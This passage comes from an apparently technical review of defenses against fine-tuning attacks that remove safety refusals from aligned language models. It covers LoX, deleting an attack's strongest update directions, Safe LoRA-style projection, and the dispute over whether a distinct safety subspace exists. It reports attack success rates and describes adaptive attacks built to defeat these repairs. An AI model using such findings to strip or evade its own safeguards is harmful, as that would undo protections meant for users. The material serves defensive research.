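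A developer can do this before releasing a model, so, unlike a projection or a penalty, it does not require control over later training. Perin and colleagues tested it with k = 6 on the Llama-2-7B model they had aligned with 65,600 examples. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench as percentages, again judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 11 | 0 |
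| Alpaca | 32 | 9 |
| Dolly | 52 | 7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 84.3 | 42.3 |

The model learned the new tasks about as well with LoX as without it. Its GSM8K accuracy was 36.5% instead of 37.1%.

LoX helped some other models much less. When Perin and colleagues used a Llama model aligned on only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the success rate of the persona attack from 69.3% to 81.3%. In two Mistral models, it lowered the rate after Alpaca training by only three points, to 77% and 66%. Stronger training also reduced the benefit. On Dolly, with a higher learning rate and up to six passes through the data, the most helpful model had an attack success rate of 60% without LoX and 33% with it. On GSM8K, LoX gave no protection at the highest learning rate tested.

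Some evidence suggests that the strongest directions matter here. Strengthening a few of them generally protected the Llama model better than strengthening all of ΔW. Strengthening all of ΔW also made the output meaningless sooner. A useful further control would be to strengthen six weaker directions by the same total amount.

### Removing an attack's strongest directions

A defender who has both the original and the attacked model can also look for the damage in the difference between their weights. Lee and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update into 16 directions, because their LoRA adapters had rank 16, and deleted the two strongest. They tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B after attacks with 5 to 100 harmful examples. The models again refused 76–100% of harmful requests, and refusals of harmless requests did not increase.

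Deleting two random directions never raised refusals above 26%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the two strongest directions account for far more of the update than two random ones. In Llama, the two strongest accounted for about 69% of the squared change after training on 100 harmful examples. They accounted for about 65% after training on harmless data, so a concentrated update doesn't indicate that the training data was harmful.

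The repair also removes some of what the model learned from harmless data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on nine mixed datasets and deleted the smallest number of directions that restored refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of the gain in predicting reference answers, but only 28% of the gain in how closely their own answers matched those references.

These repairs followed short attacks on the attention matrices alone. When Lee and colleagues also attached adapters to the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, the repair restored refusals to only 74% of the original rate. With the same adapters and eight passes through the data instead of three, it restored them to 35%. Between the first and eighth passes, the update became more than three times as large, and the part left after the repair grew roughly threefold. The update did not become less concentrated, since its two strongest directions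 held about half of the squared update after one pass and 60% after eight. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely.

### Shrinking the update as a control

Safe LoRA and AsFT both shrink an update, so any test of the alignment direction has to separate its effect from the effect of size. Lee and colleagues did this with a Safe LoRA-style projection on Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they scaled each matrix's update down to the size of the projected one without changing its direction. They also projected the update onto a subspace spanned by random directions.

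The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the model refused. Lee and colleagues designed both adaptive attacks to get around the removal of the two strongest directions, not the projection.

| | Size kept | Ordinary attack, all matrices | Ordinary attack, attention only | First adaptive attack | Second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2–6 |
| Projection onto ΔW | 8–17 | 88–96 | 80–94 | 94–98 | 92–94 |
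| Equal shrinkage | 8–17 | 48–78 | 28–70 | 94–98 | 92–94 |
| Random subspace | 42–46 | 2–36 | 2–22 | 44–78 | 94–96 |

Against the adaptive attacks, projection worked no better than shrinkage, so the direction of ΔW made no measurable difference. These attacks produced updates less than half the size of those from the ordinary attack on all matrices, and shrinking them by about nine tenths brought the model close enough to its original weights to refuse again.

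Projection beat shrinkage against the ordinary attacks, so size can't explain its whole effect. But this doesn't show that ΔW is a safety direction, because projection also changes the direction that the attack's training found, and almost any change of direction might make an update less effective. The random subspace couldn't test this properly because it left updates about three to five times as large as the ΔW projection did. A random projection followed by shrinkage to the same size would be a better control.

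The projection also had to remove most of the update, keeping only 8–17% of its size. With a threshold of 0.5, which let more of the update through, refusal rates after the ordinary attacks were no higher than 4%. Because these attacks used only harmful data, the test didn't measure how much of a customer's legitimate training would survive.

### The dispute over a distinct safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that ΔW has no set of directions specific to safety. They fine-tuned aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems or harmful examples, then kept only the part of each update that lay along the strongest directions of ΔW.

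Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the strongest directions of ΔW than useful ones. For both, the share of the squared update that survived rose in proportion to the number of directions kept, as it did for random directions. But the surviving part had more effect when it lay along the strongest directions, where mathematics updates improved accuracy more and harmful updates made the answers more harmful.

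The differences were modest. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples. Keeping the strongest half of ΔW's directions gave 55% accuracy and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, while keeping a random half gave 53% and 1.63. The aligned model started at 47% and 1.55.

This seems to contradict the result from Lee and colleagues, in which projecting the update onto ΔW repaired the model and projecting it onto random directions mostly did not. The size of the remaining update probably explains the difference. Lee and colleagues' random projection left a much larger update than their projection onto ΔW, while the projections that Ponkshe and colleagues compared left updates of about equal size. In that comparison, keeping the part along ΔW was slightly worse for safety, which is the opposite of the assumption behind Safe LoRA.

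Ponkshe and colleagues then did the reverse and removed the part of the mixed updates that lay along ΔW. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematics accuracy. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and accuracy less sharply. This is evidence against using ΔW to filter harmful content out of an update.

They also measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlap. The harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. If alignment and harmful training acted on the same safety mechanism in opposite ways, their updates should have overlapped most instead. When they replaced the released chat models with ones that had received only safety training, the safety and mathematics updates overlapped most. The pattern held when they used DPO for the safety training.

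These results are good evidence that a defender can't find a safety subspace from ΔW and use it to filter updates. Ponkshe and colleagues also conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but this doesn't follow from their results. A harmful update may remove refusals without reversing the changes made by alignment training, so a lack of overlap between the two sets of changes doesn't show that alignment training spread safety over general-purpose directions. Wei and colleagues had also found directions that were fairly specific to refusal by using the model's outputs instead of ΔW.

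Ponkshe and colleagues' evidence from internal vectors has a similar problem. They found that harmful and harmless prompts produce vectors in overlapping subspaces, but two groups of points can lie in the same plane and still be on opposite sides of a line. This is why the probes that Lee and colleagues trained could separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

LoX can also work even if the strongest directions of ΔW are not specific to safety. A direction in Uₖ specifies only a pattern that a matrix can add to its output. ΔW also determines which inputs produce that pattern, how strongly, and with which sign. LoX amplifies all of this, which strengthens the refusals that alignment training taught. A projection constrains only the output patterns, so fine-tuning can still connect the same patterns to different inputs or reverse their sign.
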